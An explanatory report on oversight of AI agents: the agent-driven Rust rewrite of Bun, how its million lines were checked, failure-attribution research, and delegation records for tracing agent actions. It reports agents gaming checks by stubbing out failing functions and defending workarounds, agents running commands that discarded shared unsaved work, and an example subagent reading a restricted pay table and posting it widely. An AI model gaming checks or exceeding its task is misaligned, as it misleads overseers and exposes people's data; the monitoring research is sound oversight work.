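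The full run went wrong after about two minutes. One agent ran a command that sets aside all unsaved changes in a shared folder, another ran the command that brings them back, and a third discarded everything since the last saved version. Garg had seen a subagent run the first of these commands without losing any work. Sumner didn't have the disk space to give every agent its own copy of the code, so he had Claude add a ban on such commands to the agents' instructions. He then divided the work among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each.

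At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The code didn't work yet, because Sumner had also forbidden them to run the compiler, which was too slow to use after every change. When the compiler did run, it produced about 16,000 errors. Sumner asked for every component to compile, and some agents did this by replacing failing functions with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and within a few hours both habits had stopped.

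When a fault kept recurring, he always changed the process that produced it instead of correcting each file by hand. Anthropic presents this as the main lesson of the project. One added sentence can correct hundreds of files, but a mistaken one can spoil just as many.

Because an instruction wasn't always enough, Sumner used the operating system to limit the memory and processing power available to Bun's tests, some of which write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. The machine still crashed several times. On the team's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On May 14, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand, and merged the change.

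The agents produced 690 million tokens of output. Together with the text they read, this would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. If a line of code averages ten tokens, the merged code makes up about 1.5% of what the agents wrote. The rest included reviews, reasoning, and code that other agents later replaced.

### Six days or eleven

Some reports put the rewrite at six days and others at eleven. They measure different things:

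| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, Sumner starts | May 14, merge | 11 |
| May 4, first commit | May 14, merge | 10 |
| May 8, pull request opens | May 14, merge | 6 |
| May 3, Sumner starts | May 9, 99.8% of tests pass on one version of Linux | 6 |

Liu (2026), in *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite*, counts from the opening of the pull request. The May 9 date comes from Anderson (2026), who reported in *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*, on the day of the merge, that Sumner had announced the test result five days earlier. The whole job up to the merge took eleven days, though some preparation may have come before those eleven days, since heise's *AI Porting* reports that the project's branch first appeared at the end of April.

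Sources also differ slightly on the number of commits (saved changes). *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, reports 6,755, and Sumner reports 6,778. Half of the commits came within nine seconds of the previous one.

None of these periods includes the work between the merge and the stable release. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced that release on August 20, 98 days after the merge. A manager who hears that agents rewrote Bun in eleven days should add those fourteen weeks when planning a similar project.

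### How long it would take to read

Suppose that a careful reviewer can read 400 lines of code an hour. This is an assumption, and the true speed would vary with the difficulty of the code and the reviewer's knowledge of it. The sum is

1,009,000 ÷ 400 ≈ 2,500 hours,

or about 63 working weeks of 40 hours. Other speeds give very different totals, but none that fits into eleven days:

| Lines read per hour | Hours | Working weeks |
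|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5,045 | 126 |
| 400 | 2,523 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 1,009 | 25 |

To check the translation properly, a reviewer would also need to read the original Bun code, which had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. At 400 lines an hour, reading both would take about 3,900 hours, or 97 weeks.

Adding reviewers would have shortened the wait, but the total hours of reading would have stayed the same. At 400 lines an hour, 63 people could have read the new code in a week, though Anthropic would have had to find 63 people who understood Bun. Keeping up with the agents at their fastest would have taken 195 reviewers. Reading all the code would have taken 2,523 hours, so at any rate above about $65 an hour, the review would have cost more than the $165,000 spent on the agents.

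Sumner estimated that the rewrite would have taken three engineers a year, or about 156 working weeks in total. Reading every new line would have taken one reviewer 63 weeks. A company that required this review would still have kept more than half the saving in labour, but with one reviewer it would have waited over a year for the result.

Liu points out that two automated reviewers had approved the pull request, while the only human reviewer on its list had not yet responded. He concludes that no human had read all of the code. Sumner, who merged the pull request, wasn't on that list, and he says he read a lot of the Rust side by side with the Zig. The two accounts are compatible, because even if Sumner had read for ten hours a day on all eleven days, he would have covered only 44,000 lines at the assumed speed, or a little over 4% of the code.

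Liu also writes that no human wrote a single line, but the project's history leaves some doubt about that. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* reports that 88 commits carry the time zone of Sumner's computer and the other 6,667 carry that of the automated system. A time zone doesn't show who wrote the code, but Sumner evidently stepped in directly from time to time.

### What the tests missed

Bun's tests were the main substitute for reading the code. The Bun team had written them in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner reports that the team skipped or deleted no tests.

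Few projects start with such a good set of tests. Anthropic advises developers to run their tests on the original program, which should pass, and then on a deliberately broken copy, which should fail. Without the second step, developers can't tell whether a program passes because it has no faults or because the tests can't find them.

By July 8, the Bun team knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and failed in the Rust one. It had fixed them all. Sumner describes several:

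| What went wrong | Cause |
|---|---|
| Live updating broke in some web projects | An agent put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from release builds |
| Reading some text files crashed the program | The Zig code ignored a leftover byte at the end, but the Rust code stopped |
| Some large projects crashed | An agent left in a temporary number, which cut the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272 |
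| A package called "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" | The Rust code processed color markers after inserting the name instead of before |

These faults depend on a particular build, an unusual file, a very large project or the look of the screen. A test finds them only if someone has thought to create those conditions. Reading the code might have worked better than testing for the filename limit, because the agent had noted in a comment beside the number that it was a placeholder until a later phase.

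Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, objects to relying on the tests at all. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why Bun's Zig code had so many bugs if its tests were good enough to catch everything. If they weren't, he sees no reason to trust them to check a million lines that nobody had reviewed. He thinks projects get rid of bugs mainly by giving engineers time to find them, and that Bun had put new features first.

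Sumner's post came out a day before Kelley's, but it already contains much of the Bun team's answer. Sumner didn't claim that the tests would catch everything, and he wrote that a change of this size was bound to cause some regressions. Besides the tests, he relied on adversarial review and on correcting the process. He also expected Rust's compiler to reject many of the memory faults that the tests had missed in Zig.

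Tests of a translation mainly have to show whether the new program behaves like the old one. Users may be no worse off if the tests missed a bug in the Zig version and an agent copied it faithfully, but the filename fault shows that a copied bug can do new harm. The Zig code had a small counting error that users were unlikely to trigger because the limit was so high. The agents copied the error but lowered the limit, and real projects began to crash.

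The compiler covers only part of this gap. Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for memory safety there themselves. A week after the merge, Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) listed 13,365 such blocks. By July they contained about 4% of the Rust code, and most were single lines connecting Bun to libraries in other languages. The audit also found functions presented as safe that could still cause memory faults. Kelley is therefore right that passing the old tests was weak evidence about new kinds of mistake, but the compiler gave the Bun team good evidence about one large and familiar kind.

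### What the reviewers and Sumner could miss

Two agents reviewed every change, and Sumner's examples of what they caught are faults that a tired human reviewer might well have missed. He doesn't say what share of faults they caught. The 19 regressions show that some got through, and because the reviewers were also Claude agents, they may have tended to miss the same faults as the agents that wrote the code.

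Liu warns that an agent may make each function behave just like the original and still break a rule that spans many functions and that the original programmer never wrote down. For example, one function might rely on another never running twice at the same time. A human translator could break such a rule too. A reviewer who sees one change at a time is unlikely to notice, and tests would reveal the fault only under the right load. Liu expects such faults to appear as unexplained crashes months later, when engineers face code that none of them has fully read.

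Sumner answers that the new code is familiar because the agents kept the structure of the original. He argues that anyone who understands the Zig version of a function can understand the Rust version, and he prints the two side by side to show it. This is a good answer for a close translation, but it would be much weaker for a program that agents had designed from scratch, because there would be no earlier version to compare it with.

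For most of the eleven days, Sumner watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when he saw something wrong. This worked well for recurring faults, such as the destructive commands and the empty functions, but was less suited to a fault that occurred once in one file. It also depended on Sumner's knowledge of Bun, since he had written the first version himself. Gergely lists a motivated engineer who knows the code very well among the conditions for repeating the result. A manager who asks agents for work in an unfamiliar field can't supervise them this way.

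Reading a sample has a similar limit. Suppose Sumner read 44,000 lines, chosen at random, and would have recognized any regression he saw. With 19 regressions scattered through 1,009,000 lines, he would have found 0.8 of them on average, with a 43% chance of finding none. A sample can show whether agents are leaving functions empty in one file out of ten, but it is unreliable for finding a fault that occurs once in 50,000 lines.

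After the merge, the Bun team set up fuzzing to direct human attention to rare faults in all the parts of Bun that interpret code and data files. In fuzzing, a program generates enormous numbers of unusual inputs and records any that cause a failure. By July, this had run those parts 100 billion times and led to about 15 pull requests, few enough for people to read carefully. Claude wrote the fixes and people reviewed them.

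There was also early evidence from use that the code worked. From June 17, new versions of Claude Code ran on the Rust version of Bun, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. Prisma (2026), a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, reported that a memory leak and a connection failure it had seen in the Zig version did not recur. Prisma was promoting its own service and tested only for failures it already knew about, but it had no part in the rewrite.

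Bun 1.4.1 followed on September 4 with fixes for 202 issues (Sumner, 2026, *Bun v1.4.1*). Some of those issues may be much older than the rewrite, so the total doesn't measure the agents' mistakes. The record supports a fairly favourable view of the rewrite, but Liu's question about whether people can maintain the code for years is still open.

### A proof that nobody has to read in full

Four months after the rewrite, a much larger body of agent work needed far less reading. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the agents reached their result after about 88 hours. They had sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, nearly 190 times the output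 of the Bun agents. A person reading full time at 240 words a minute would need more than 3,000 years to read it all.

Nobody needs to do so to know that the result is correct, because an OpenAI model took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Any mistakes the agents made along the way matter only if they survive into the final proof, and the checker would reject them there.

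Kelley's objection doesn't apply here. A proof covers every case its theorem describes, while Bun's tests cover only the situations someone thought to include. People still have to read the theorem's statement and definitions, because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. But a mathematician can compare the theorem with the original problem without reading 130 billion tokens.

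The checker could not show where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on related problems, using OpenAI's Codex among other tools. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

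### Reports with neither tests nor proofs

Much of the work organisations give agents has no proof checker or test suite. A market study or a summary of a thousand complaints may be wrong in ways that no program can detect.

Anthropic recommends having agents build tests for software projects that lack them. Mike Krieger, who helps lead one of its product groups, moved an internal tool from Python to TypeScript over a weekend, producing 165,000 lines of code. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic tasks on the old and new versions and compared the results. It then designed a larger set of tests and ran it four nights in a row, fixing what failed. This worked because the old program's results could serve as the correct answers, whereas a new market study usually has no earlier version to compare with.

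Readers may still be able to check part of a report mechanically. Bun's AI-produced audit of its unsafe code is an example. Its count of 13,365 unsafe blocks comes from a single search command, which Bun published so that anyone could run it again. The audit also concludes that about 9,300 of the blocks could become safe code, which no command can confirm. For the largest groups of blocks, two AI classifiers judged the cases separately and a third settled their disagreements. The figures for most of the smaller groups are estimates.

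One of those rounds of classification covered 3,531 blocks. If a programmer needed five minutes to judge each one, checking them all would take 294 hours, but checking a random 100 would take a little over eight. An outsider could check such a sample because Bun published the individual judgements, which wouldn't be possible with a report that gave only totals. Anyone who commissions an analysis from agents should ask for the individual judgements as well as the summary, even if nobody intends to read most of them.

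Gergely describes concern about a "massive increase in code review load" as a new trend among software companies, but this doesn't show how many extra hours reviewers work or how many errors they miss. Organisations that rely on reviewers can measure both themselves.

A company can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some, an idea borrowed from Anthropic's advice about tests. Suppose it puts ten false statements into a long report without telling the reviewer where they are, and the reviewer finds seven of them along with 14 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer catches about 70%, so the report had about 20 genuine errors and about six remain. Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate, so the true catch rate could plausibly be between 35% and 93%, which would leave between one and 26 genuine errors. Repeating the exercise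 over several reports would narrow the range. The company must also remove the planted errors afterwards.

Review is also limited by time. A reviewer who has eight hours and needs ten minutes to check each claim against its source can check 48 claims. If agents return a report with 500 claims, the reviewer could check a random 48 and find them all correct, yet at the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 28 of the other 452 could still be wrong. That may be acceptable for a general picture of a market. If one wrong claim could ruin a contract, the company should ask the agents for no more than 48 claims or give the reviewer more time before anyone signs.

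## Failure-tracing experiments: which agent made the mistake

When a reviewer finds a wrong claim in work that several agents produced, someone has to trace it to its source before deciding what to change. Researchers call this failure attribution. A person or a language model gets the full log of a failed run and must name the agent responsible and the step at which failure became unavoidable. A step is one agent's turn, such as sending a message or using a tool.

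On the first public collection of such logs, the best method tested with Claude Sonnet 5.5 identifies the right agent 70% of the time and the right step 46% of the time. These scores are hard to interpret because experts often disagree about which step was the mistake, and researchers define that step differently.

### The 2025 study

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced that collection, called Who&When, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. It contains 184 failed attempts at research questions that required tools such as a web browser. In 126 of them, a program assembled a team of agents for the question, and the logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and their logs have up to 130 steps.

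Three experts labelled the agent and step at fault in each log. They discussed uncertain cases until all three agreed, then checked one another's labels. The work took about 84 hours, nearly half an hour per log. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels.

The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, do the same job in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. These are the averages across both kinds of log, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

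| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving the log | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The study's abstract attributes the two best scores, 53.5% for finding the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, to "the best method", but they come from different methods. Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent but worse than guessing for finding the step.

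The methods were more useful across many failures than for a single one. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the agent that most often made the mistake in the Magentic-One logs. A team could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even if it couldn't trust the methods' answer for any particular run.

### Results with current models

In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, reported results for newer models on part of Who&When:

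| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

They conclude that reliably finding the step remains difficult "regardless of model family". The percentages imply a test set of only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the two Opus models' results on long logs differ by a single log.

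Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to pick out the faulty step from the internal activity of smaller models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe found 48% of the faulty steps in short logs, while prompting the model to identify them found at most 14%. The researchers infer that the model's internal activity contains information missing from its answers. But the probe, unlike the model, had learned from labelled examples, so some of the gap may come from learning where mistakes usually occur.

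The 46% result comes from Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, who tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on all 184 logs in November. Their method starts from the final answer and works backwards, following the hand-overs between agents and any distinctive numbers or phrases that reappear. It then shows the model those steps in detail, with a brief outline of the whole run. They compared it with reading the whole log and with RAFFLES, an earlier method that examines suspicious steps over several rounds:

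| Method, with Sonnet 5.5 | Agent, all logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs | Step, all logs | Tokens per log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 66% | 40% | 3% | 28% | 12,400 |
| RAFFLES | 64% | 48% | 36% | 44% | 53,500 |
| CoLFA | 70% | 52% | 33% | 46% | 10,700 |

CoLFA was slightly more accurate than RAFFLES and used a fifth as many tokens. The model was given the correct answer to each question, which an investigator may not have.

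Sonnet 5.5 found two of 58 steps (3%). The older Sonnet 5 found eight of 28 in the October test, so the prompt and scoring probably matter more here than the difference between the models.

Many current runs are much longer than those in Who&When. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, from programming, travel planning and other tasks. In half of them, at least 48 more steps followed the decisive mistake. On a subset of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the step with the decisive mistake 17% of the time when it read the whole log, and 30% of the time with the researchers' method, which retrieves suspicious steps together with the instructions that led to them. Kimi K3 had the highest score of any model, 31.5%.

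Scores for naming the agent at fault can overstate how well a method works. With a smaller DeepSeek model, the researchers' method named the right role in 51% of all 1,140 runs, but always guessing the role most often at fault in each type of task would have been right in 40%.

### How good are the labels?

A model's score cannot be more reliable than the labels it is compared with. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had two or more people independently label some of the long runs. Pairs of labellers chose the same role 66% of the time and the same step 40% of the time. In 38% of pairs, the two choices were more than 20 steps apart.

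*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct answer. Kim and colleagues asked three experts to mark every step in 289 logs that helped cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, 56% were marked by only one expert and only 16% by all three. For example, one expert might object to an agent starting by writing code instead of searching the web, while another finds that acceptable.

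The researchers therefore had models rank the steps likely to contain the mistake and compared the rankings with the experts' votes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short logs and 0.44 on long ones, against 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. A ranked list helps someone repairing a system, who can start with the steps that several readers mark. But disagreement among experts can't explain all the low scores elsewhere, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 17% to 30% against the same labels when it received better-organised evidence.

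Another way to avoid the disagreement is to cause the failure deliberately. Who&When Pro inserts an error into successful runs and keeps the runs that then fail. *ReCast* (2026) puts the collection at 12,326 runs. The location of each error is known, but inserted errors can be too easy to recognize.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether models could find the errors in 311 runs of a text game. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found between 56% and 59% of them. A simple word classifier found them all, although it looked at each step separately and could not check it against the rest of the run. The researchers also trained two small models on the labels, and both scored above 99%. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning text after each error, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The models had learned that the reasoning in these logs stopped at the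 error, which would not help with a real failure.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One failures, the model provider's content filter stopped the main agent, and the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had written. Most of these runs are labeled as another agent's mistake. That agent may well have made one earlier, but correcting it wouldn't necessarily prevent the filter from stopping the next run.

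### What makes a step decisive

Zhang, Yin and colleagues define the decisive step by imagining a corrected run. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run *τ* in which an agent makes a mistake at step *t*. Leave the earlier steps alone, replace the mistake with a correct action, and call the resulting run *τ*ₜ. The mistake is decisive if

*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*ₜ) = 0.

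If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

In the 2025 definition, the actions after step *t* are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this removes every later mistake too, so almost any mistake is decisive as long as the task was still possible. The earliest mistake would always be blamed, even if it was harmless. The labellers evidently didn't apply the rule this way, since they looked for the most severe mistakes, and the researchers admit that severity can be subjective.

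A stricter version would correct one step and leave the other mistakes in place. This fails when two errors are each enough to ruin the result, because the run still fails after either one is corrected, so neither counts as decisive. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) raises the related problem that a failure may result from a series of decisions that each looked reasonable at the time.

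Other researchers have chosen different rules:

- Zhang, Feng and colleagues look for the step that introduced the error. They blame an instruction if it already contained the error and the recipient simply carried it out.
- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching the error and missed it, they blame that agent.
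- *SearchAuditor* (2026) uses the opposite rule, under which the step that set the run on the wrong path remains decisive even if a later agent could have rescued it.

The choice between the last two rules will often matter. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Claude analysed 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence.

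### One failure, three culprits

Suppose a charity asks an agent, "How much did we spend on train travel in March, after refunds?" The correct answer is £1,700. The run goes like this:

1. The main agent tells a search subagent, "List our March train bookings and their cost."
2. The search subagent returns bookings worth £2,000. They include a £300 ticket that the train company refunded, as the booking record shows.
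3. The main agent asks a checking subagent to compare the list with the bank statement, subtract any refunds and return the total.
4. The checking subagent misses the refund and returns £2,000.
5. The main agent reports £2,000 to the charity.

| Rule | Agent to blame | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest mistake, with all later steps then done correctly | Main agent, step 1 | It didn't mention refunds |
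| Step that introduced the error | Search subagent, step 2 | The wrong amount first appears here |
| Point at which failure became inevitable | Checking subagent, step 4 | It had the job of subtracting refunds |

Even these verdicts depend on judgement, because someone who considers the omission in step 1 an error in itself would blame the main agent under the second rule too. Each verdict also suggests a different repair: a fuller delegation message, a search subagent that reports refunds without being asked, or a better check.

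Suppose the checking subagent also adds up the list wrongly and returns £2,050. Correcting only the refund gives £1,750, and correcting only the addition gives £2,000. Both totals are still wrong because the charity needs both corrections, so no agent is to blame under the stricter version of the 2025 definition.

The vague instruction raises a different problem, because it made the error more likely but not certain. Suppose the search subagent includes refunded tickets in 60% of runs with the original message and in 5% with a clearer one, and that the checking subagent never notices. The clearer message then raises the success rate from 40% to 95%. An investigator who changes the message, reruns the job once and gets £1,700 has learned little, because the original message would have produced the same answer in 40% of runs. The investigator has to run both versions many times to measure the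 effect of the message.

### Running the failure again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, want it to be standard for researchers to restore a run to a chosen step, change one thing and let the agent continue. They argue that someone reading a finished log can't tell the cause of a failure from something that merely happened in the same run.

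A restored run can differ from the original if the saved copy leaves out part of the environment's state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers included it, all 24 matched the original run. They used a fixed program in place of a language model, so the test doesn't show how often incomplete copies would mislead someone investigating real agents.

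Reruns have helped only modestly so far. Chen and colleagues let an AI investigator rerun parts of 220 failed runs, and its accuracy in identifying the step where the mistake occurred rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. Outside a test environment, the first run may have sent an email or changed a file, so a second run would start from different conditions.

Investigators of real incidents therefore still depend heavily on reading logs, often with AI help. In August 2026, outside investigators of an incident at OpenAI relied on AI to sift about 1,300 transcripts and found that the AI was sometimes wrong. The agents in the transcripts were separate runs and had not started one another.

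*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating an AI's verdict as a claim, backed by enough evidence for another reviewer to challenge it, rather than automatically recording it as the cause. In the train example, the AI reader should cite the refund in the booking record and the wording of the instruction in step 3. A person could check both in a minute or two.

### What the log must contain

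Chen and colleagues measured how much an investigator loses when parts of the record are missing. Their full logs contain everything each agent received and produced at each step, including its tool calls and their results. They also describe the agents' standing instructions, their tools and the design of the system. The researchers removed some of this and tested the same AI investigator again:

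| What the investigator had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 66% | 30% |
| No system description | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Accuracy fell most when the agents' inputs were missing, especially accuracy in identifying the step where the mistake happened. Who&When contains only the agents' outputs, and Chen and colleagues judge that nobody could reliably assign blame in at least 21% of its cases. A subagent's inputs include the delegation message, which Codex now encrypts for some models.

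*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, sets out what developers and the organisations using agents should keep for investigators: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The researchers want this material because an incident can have causes outside the agent's reasoning, such as its training data or a malicious instruction on a web page. Public reports usually leave out the more sensitive parts, such as the agent's reasoning and browsing history, so investigators need to be able to request them.

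A log must also show what each agent was supposed to do. If the charity had kept only the outputs, it couldn't tell a bad instruction from a bad execution, just as the Codex user can't.

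## Delegation records: a proposal for tracing work back to its instruction

A log helps trace faults only if it covers the whole agent tree. In a company, the actions of one tree may be spread across the separate logs of a file store, a customer database and a chat service. Each log records what an agent did but not which task it was working on. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proposes giving every delegation a number and attaching it to each action as it happens. Mishra and Sharad work at Splunk, a part of Cisco that sells software for searching logs.

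### Why ordinary traces break

Engineers usually use a trace to follow a request through several programs. The first program gives the request an identifier and passes that identifier with every call it makes. Each program records its own step and the step that called it, and these records form a tree of calls.

This works only if every program passes the identifier on. A new trace may start when a subagent runs in a separate system or when an agent retries a step later. One trace can also contain work for two different tasks. Traces record which call led to which, but after an incident people also want to know on whose authority an agent acted.

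In one of Mishra and Sharad's examples, an agent reads a document, searches a Slack channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary and writes a report. Each action has its own trace. An investigator finds one task when grouping the actions by time, two by tool and five by trace. There are 52 ways to sort five actions into groups, and the logs are consistent with all of them.

The researchers also prove, more generally, that nobody can recover the right grouping from a log if nothing in it depends on which task an action belonged to, because moving an action to another task would leave the log unchanged. This follows almost directly from the assumption, and real logs often contain some clues to the grouping. One of the paper's illustrations also fails, because it divides six actions first by trace and then by tool to show two conflicting groupings, but both divisions put the same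 actions together.

A session number is a common workaround for tracing work back to its instruction. But subagents may have their own sessions, a retry can create a new one, and a plain session number doesn't show that one session began under another.

### A number for every delegation

Mishra and Sharad put a program called a gateway between the agents and their tools. When a person gives an agent a task, the gateway creates a delegation number and ties it to that person's login. A subagent either works under the same number or gets a new one linked to its parent's. The gateway records every tool call that passes through it. An investigator can find everything agents did for a request by searching for the original number and all its descendants, even if some subagents ran elsewhere and left separate traces.

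The gateway assigns the numbers because a faulty or manipulated agent could otherwise attribute its actions to someone else's task. If a call arrives without a number, the gateway marks the delegation as unknown instead of leaving the field blank.

Every record must contain the time, an event number, the delegation number, the person, the agent, the tool, and the kind of action, such as "read" or "share". The parent's delegation number is optional, as are the file's name and sensitivity label. An organisation that kept only the required fields could lose the connection between a subagent's delegation and the original request. It also couldn't tell a sales spreadsheet from a payroll file in the same file store.

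### A sales summary that spread

Suppose a user asks an agent, "Summarize our Q4 sales performance." In Mishra and Sharad's example, the agent takes four steps. The table shows how their records might describe them, with invented labels in the last two columns:

| Step | Action | What the agent touched | Sensitivity | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | Sales spreadsheet | Internal | None |
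| 2 | Search | Customer database | Confidential | None |
| 3 | Read | Table of employees' pay | Restricted | None |
| 4 | Share | Detailed breakdown on Slack | Unknown | A broad channel |

The user asked for the first step, and the second is plausible. The third goes beyond the task, and the fourth spreads the result. All four records have the same delegation number, so an investigator can see that they belong to one piece of work. The investigator can spot the problem in step 3 from the resource type and sensitivity label, and the one in step 4 from the action and audience.

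The researchers call this kind of spread drift. For a delegation *d*, they define its envelope as

Env(*d*) = the set of all combinations (tool type, action, resource type, sensitivity)

that occur in actions under *d* or any of its descendants. Drift occurs when this set grows in a way the organisation monitors, such as a first share or a higher sensitivity level, and nobody has recorded an approval that widens the task. They suggest a simple detector that treats a task's early actions as normal and flags later additions that could do serious harm.

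The definition can miss drift, because an agent that opened the pay table first would make it part of the normal pattern. It can also flag work that the user requested. If the user in the example had asked for a memo as well as a summary, an organisation that monitors first writes would still count writing the memo as drift.

The envelope doesn't include the audience either. In the memo version, the agent shares its work with a restricted finance channel, but this could produce the same combination as sharing it with a broad one. A search for external sharing would miss both because the channels are inside the company. To catch step 4, the organisation would have to record the audience and add it to the definition. Mishra and Sharad present drift as a reason to review a task, not as proof that an agent did something wrong.

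### What the tests measured

The researchers simulated a company with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, then tried to reconstruct each delegation from ordinary logs. These are the median shares of a delegation's actions that each method found:

| Kind of work | Traces only | Time windows | Traces and time combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads from several tools | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Work with subagents | 100% | 100% | 100% |
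| Repeated attempts | 4% | 100% | 100% |

With delegation numbers, 100% of the actions that pass through the gateway can be traced to their original instruction by design, because the simulation identifies that instruction in each record. Only 80% of tool calls in the simulation passed through the gateway.

The combined method seems to do just as well, but only on a measure that ignores actions wrongly included from other tasks. A method that put every action in the company into one group would also score 100%. Mishra and Sharad don't report how many actions each method wrongly included, but they do report how many different groupings fit the same logs. For the combined method, the median ranged from 1,107 to 107,718, depending on the kind of work. An investigator using it would probably find the relevant actions but have trouble telling them apart from everyone else's.

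The simulation also leaves out the most important case for agent trees, which is subagents whose traces have broken apart. In the work with subagents, each delegation produced a single connected trace, so traces alone were enough. The other two kinds of work broke into medians of 35 and 55 unconnected pieces per delegation.

In a smaller test with real tool calls, the average record grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. If each of the 155 subagents in the earlier tree made 100 tool calls, their records would total about 9 megabytes. By the researchers' own count, a typical search needed one to three operations instead of six to fourteen.

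### What the records leave out

These records show what agents did and under whose task, but not whether the delegation message matched what the person meant. As with Codex's encrypted messages, an investigator couldn't tell whether a subagent opened the pay table because the main agent had asked for a comparison with salaries, because of an instruction hidden in a document, or on its own initiative. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge this limit, and their records deliberately exclude prompts and file contents.

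Work can also go wrong without any drift. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate request but leaves out the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A delegation record would show the right agent making one permitted booking under the contractor's task.

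The five authors work at Gradient Institute and wrote the report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which funded it. The conclusions are their own, and the department does not guarantee the report's accuracy.

They recommend that agents pass tasks to one another using a form with fixed fields, so that an empty "departure airport" field makes the booking agent stop and ask. They also recommend logging both each message and what each agent inferred from it. That could reveal the assumption about the executive, though they note elsewhere that a model's stated reasoning does not always match what it acts on.

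### Whether to store the messages

An organisation could also keep the delegation messages, which take up little space. At 150 words each, the 155 messages in the earlier tree would take up about 140 kilobytes, far less than the records of the agents' actions. Keeping everything the agents read would take much more space, 310 megabytes if each subagent sent its model 20 requests averaging 100 kilobytes.

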